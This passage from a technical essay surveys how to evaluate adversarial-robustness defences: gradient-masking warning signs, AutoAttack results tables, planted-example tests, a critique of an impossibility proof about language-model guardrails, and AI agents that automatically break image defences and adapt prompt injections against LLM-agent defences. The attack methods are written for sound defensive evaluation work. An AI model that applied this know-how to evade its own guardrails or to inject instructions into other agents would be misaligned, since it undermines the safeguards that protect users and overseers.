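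His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
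3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For large n, it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement. So no checker can verify such a proof.

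Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies, but a one-line program can catch them all.

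Real policies are about meaning, which is much harder to check. Vassilev's many examples of how ambiguous language can disguise a harmful request support his conclusion better than his theorem does, as do the results of Nasr and colleagues. He also offers a version of the theorem for models that limit prompt length. The number of forbidden prompts is then finite, so a complete list could in principle catch them all, but he points out that the Earth does not have the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

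Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't establish how many such prompts exist or how hard they are to find. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding them. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new exploit would take more resources than attackers have. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 were far from achieving this, since the median successful search needed at most 46 queries against any of them.

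## Tests that tell the cases apart

Many of the inflated scores in the earlier cases came from attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to the margin. When an attack fails, an evaluator therefore has to find out whether the defence stopped it or the attack was weak.

### Five warning signs

When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the ICLR 2018 defences, they listed five kinds of result that suggest masked gradients. Each compares two attacks, or two settings of one attack, where we know in advance which should do better.

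- **One step beats many.** PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, and it can correct its direction on the way. If it does worse, the later gradients are leading it away from adversarial examples.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is never weaker.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** In the linear example, random changes moved the score about a tenth as far as chosen ones. A useful gradient should easily beat guessing.
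- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.** This attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so it should succeed every time.
- **A larger radius does no further harm.** Every perturbation within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so robust accuracy can only stay level or fall. If it stays level over a wide range, the attack has probably stalled.

These comparisons test the attack, and a bad result doesn't prove that the network is fragile. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report a false alarm of this kind, though they don't describe it as one. An MNIST network kept 93.97% accuracy under a gradient-free black-box attack and 94.88% under the best of three gradient attacks, so the black-box attack was stronger. But a proof showed that the network's robust accuracy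 was at least 93.32%, so the gradient attacks had missed only a few adversarial examples.

Gomes ran most of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy under attack. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published variants of adversarial training. The black-box attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | Black-box, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
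|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

Doubling the radius lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 21.5 points but Adversarial Interpolation's by only 3.5. Adversarial Interpolation also kept 4.0% accuracy against an attacker with no limit on the radius, when it should have had none. Feature Scatter lost 6 points when the radius doubled, which is a weaker warning sign.

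Comparing white-box and black-box attacks does not reveal the collapsed network's problem if the evaluator uses PGD, because PGD works on it. The black-box attack does far better only when FGSM is the sole white-box attack. Gomes therefore proposes another sign, a large gap between the results of a single-step attack and a stronger one. The ordinary network shows that gap too, with accuracy falling from 43.0% to zero, so the gap is best read as a reason to distrust the FGSM figure.

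### The cases side by side

The next table shows the results of four tests on the earlier cases. The figures are the accuracy left under attack, except in the last row. A dash means the evaluations discussed earlier gave no result for that test. "Substitute" covers attacks that work through another network or a simplified copy of the defence, and attacks that use no gradients.

| Case | More steps | Substitute | No limit on the perturbation | Attack built for the defence |
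|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | – | FGSM succeeds, though it fails directly | – | 0% |
| Single-step training, collapsed | From 73.0% to 0.0% | 2.0%, against 73.0% under FGSM | 0.0% | Not needed |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | – | 67%, against about 80% directly | – | 30% |
| Defense-GAN | – | – | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | From 56.1% to 45.8% | 64.2%, against 50.0% directly | 0.0% | 47% |
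| Randomized smoothing | – | – | – | Cannot succeed within the certified radius |
| DiffPure | – | 46.84%, against 74.38% directly | – | 39.45% with a majority vote |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | – | 2.2%, against 77.8% directly (CrossMax alone) | – | 11% |
| MELON, for language-model agents | – | – | – | Attack success rises from 0% to 89% |

The substitute attack would have exposed more cases than any other test except attacks built for the defence. It worked better than the direct attack on every masked defence in the table where somebody tried it, and worse on multi-step adversarial training. It requires little understanding of the defence, since the evaluator can often just remove the suspicious component and attack what is left. However, a substitute attack may fail only because the two networks have different weaknesses.

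Language models have no equally simple check. The nearest equivalent is to use a different kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues did this with their competition, where people succeeded in scenarios that the automated search had failed to break.

### A defence that passes the checklist

The five signs are easy to look for, so researchers began to use them as a checklist and to claim that a defence with none of them did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

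This defence combines adversarial training with random noise in the network. Each time the network runs, it replaces a weight v by

v + α · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise with the same spread as the layer's weights. Training adjusts α, which controls how much noise the layer gets. The inventors had gone through the checklist and found none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked both versions at 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and the one with noise kept 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost 10 points. When they used EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with noise fell to 44.50%, which showed that the noise had made the network less robust. In all sixteen combinations of network, radius and type of noise they tested, the network with noise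 did worse under the averaged PGD attack than the same network without it.

Their figures also suggest why the checklist missed the masking. The noisy network's accuracy was 71.24% under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD, so the multi-step attack was still stronger than the single-step one. Noise of this strength probably makes every gradient somewhat less accurate but still useful, which would weaken all the gradient attacks together and leave them in the expected order. The checklist works best when masking makes an attack fail completely, but here masking added about 16 points to the accuracy under attack of a network that adversarial training had already made fairly robust.

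The counterexample is not quite complete, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' own checks and did not report repeating them on their ImageNet networks. Even so, the checklist would be hard to defend as proof, and Athalye's team had itself warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the list, but say that this may not catch everything either.

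### AutoAttack's four attacks

An evaluator can also run several attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack combines four such attacks, with settings fixed in advance, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.

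One version raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss called the difference of logits ratio. With z_y as the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ as the logits in descending order, it is

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss turns positive when the network misclassifies the image. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, gives −200/400, which is the same. A defence therefore can't defeat this loss just by making its logits larger. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

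The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Square Attack needs no gradients and uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. Measured accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. In the single case where it did not drop at all, the original evaluation had restarted PGD 180 times, and the two figures differed by only 0.03 points. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks show how differently the four attacks can behave:

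| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
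| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and the gradient-free attack is weaker. In the other four rows, results differ widely between attacks. For Adversarial Interpolation, the main problem was the cross-entropy loss. Switching to an untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy from 71.40% to 49.40%, and targeting nine classes lowered it to 37.54%. This probably explains why PGD lowered the network's accuracy only slightly more than FGSM did in Gomes's tests, since both attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy.

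The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It never fell more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack once fell 89 points behind. But even together, the four attacks overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all. Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks on this defence, which is a warning sign, and accuracy under the four combined was still 18.50%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an attack built for the defence. Croce and Hein had recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

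### Which defences RobustBench accepts

RobustBench, the leaderboard built around AutoAttack, restricts its entries to the kinds of classifier on which these attacks usually work. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere (as with thermometer encoding), whose output can vary for the same input (DiffPure), or that run an optimisation to classify an image (Defense-GAN).

The rules make scores easier to compare, but a network can satisfy all of them and still mask its gradients, as the collapsed FGSM networks, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation do. For this reason, the RobustBench leaderboard of more than 120 models described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) gives both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy. The second figure can be lower if somebody has found a stronger attack, and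 a gap between the two shows that AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples.

### Planting adversarial examples

The tests so far look for signs that an attack is failing. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more active test, the unit test for attacks, in which the evaluator plants an adversarial example in the defended network.

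For each test image, the method keeps the defence and most of the network but replaces the last layer with a new one that has only two outputs. The new layer is trained to give one label to the image and to random points close around it, and the other label to a point at the edge of the allowed region. That point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed on every image. The method also measures how often random guessing succeeds, to check that the test is not too easy.

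An attack on thermometer encoding that follows the true gradient would fail the test, because the gradient through the encoding is still zero. Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen published defences that others had already broken. The attacks used in the original evaluations failed it for eleven of the defences, while the stronger attacks that had broken them passed.

This check would have caught most of those weak evaluations before publication, without anyone having to invent a better attack. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the attack can find planted examples in a modified network, and the examples in the real network may be harder to find.

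### Measuring masking directly

Gomes looked for a number to measure masking without a strong attack, the way validation accuracy measures overfitting. He tried five, and two worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD produce for the same image. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average similarity between PGD's perturbations after consecutive steps. Both are high when the first gradient points in a direction that stays useful.

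The size of the gradient also did fairly well, as did the linearisation error, which measures how much the network's top score differs from a straight-line prediction. The worst measure was "robustness information", which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point DeepFool can find.

| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error | Robustness information |
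|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.16 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.34 |

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation fall between the PGD-trained network and the collapsed one on the two best metrics. This matches their accuracies in the first table, where both lost roughly 30 points between PGD and AutoAttack but still kept 39.0%. The table uses small samples, but Croce and Hein's results for the full test set differ by only two or three points.

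In the last two rows, the metrics barely distinguish the collapsed network from an ordinary one that nobody claims is robust. They measure how sharply the loss curves near the data, so a low similarity suggests masking only if the network also scores well under some attack. They would probably also fail to flag a network like the distilled ones, because Gomes treats a large gradient as the sign of trouble, and a gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ would pass as a good result. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

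### Does "Geometry Is Not Robustness" undermine these diagnostics?

The title of Durgule's August 2026 study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, suggests a deeper objection. Durgule recorded PGD's path over 20 steps on three versions of a small Fashion-MNIST network, one with ordinary training and two with PGD training at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
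|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average loss at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss along the path does not reliably indicate robustness and that the number of steps before the first error separates the networks better.

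That comparison mixes two radii. Durgule measured the losses with attacks at 0.1, where the two networks differ by only about 2 points in accuracy, so we would expect similar losses. The step count is also nearly a measure of accuracy itself, because the attack has failed on any image that survives all 20 steps.

The result for gradient alignment is more relevant to Gomes's metrics. At the first PGD step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, which was much more robust at the larger radius. A cut-off on alignment would have flagged the better network. Durgule did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack on this network, so it may be masking its gradients a little. The study used one small architecture and no network known to be masked, so it can't show how often such false alarms occur.

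"Geometry" in the title means the shape of the attack's path. The study did not measure the distance to the decision boundary, so it gives no reason to doubt the margin as a definition of robustness. It supports using alignment as a hint to investigate further rather than as a score.

### Agents that attack defences

Writing an attack for each new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In AutoAdvExBench, a language-model agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that stay within a fixed distance of the originals. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 rewritten as exercises. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its ordinary accuracy.

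Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in their first version, got 31 of the 51 defences to run as a function from images to predictions. It obtained usable derivatives for 22, a working FGSM attack for 13, and a working PGD attack for 11. Half of its 40 failures were therefore software problems before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. The later failures had familiar causes, either steps with no simple derivative or gradients that did not help the attack.

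The final version, from July 2025, has higher scores. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that their best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Models have improved considerably since then, so the current rate is probably higher.

Similar tools now exist for language-model defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts prompt injections to the defence under test. PIGuard blocked every fixed injection on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, only Progent also held against the adapted ones. The attacks worked much better when the user's request was vague, so an average across tasks can hide where an agent is vulnerable. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than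 30 existing ones.

When an AI agent breaks a defense, the result is as good as evidence as an expert's successful attack, because anyone can check the altered images or rerun the injection. For now, an agent's failure to break a defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust, particularly if the agent never got the code to run.

### The same mistake in privacy research

Evaluators of defences against model inversion have recently run into the same problem. A model inversion attack uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like, and the defences are meant to make the reconstructions fail. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, posted in October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer point out that most evaluations used one attack with fixed settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack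 relies on.

The new attack differed from the original only in its loss function and its initial learning rate, which was ten times as large. On FaceScrub, a dataset of face photographs, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a network defended with NegLS. It also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended network, so the new attack was better in general, but most of the increase for NegLS was specific to the defence. The defended network still leaked less than the undefended one, so NegLS may offer some real protection.

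The measured leakage also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained network, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90.1%. Under the better attacks and the robust judge, leakage increased with adversarial robustness much more consistently across defences. This would make sense if robust networks rely on features that people can see, since those features also make a face recognisable. A defence that only hides its gradients would then protect neither privacy nor accuracy against an attacker who adapts.

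### An order of work for an evaluator

An evaluator can start with quick checks that catch crude failures and leave the slower work for defences that survive them.

1. **State the threat model.** Fix the norm, the radius, what the attacker knows and how many attempts count. For a random defence, decide whether one error in twenty runs is a success. This step establishes what the final number will mean.
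2. **Check that the attack behaves sensibly.** Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and raise the radius until it reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is faulty and its earlier failures can be ignored.
3. **Attack a substitute.** Remove the unusual component, or train an ordinary network, and submit the resulting images to the full defence. Run a gradient-free attack too. If either beats the direct attack, the direct attack has missed adversarial examples.
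4. **Run AutoAttack if the defence suits it.** This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy that others can compare with their own. For a random defence, average the gradients over enough draws that more draws make no difference.
5. **Build an attack for the defence.** Read the code, find each step that blocks or distorts the gradient, and replace it on the backward pass or choose a loss that avoids it. Success lowers the upper limit, often by a lot.
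6. **Test the final attack on planted examples.** If it misses them, return to the previous step. If it finds them, its failures on the real defence become reasonable evidence of robustness, though not proof.
7. **Measure distances as well as accuracy.** Search for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and compare the results with those for an undefended network. This shows whether the boundary seems to have moved, and by how much. A certificate, where one is available, adds a lower limit that no later attack can reduce.
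8. **Check the finished examples and publish them with the code.** Measure every perturbation from the original image, and run the examples on the inventors' own version of the defence. The oversized perturbations in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning both came to light because other people could examine the code.
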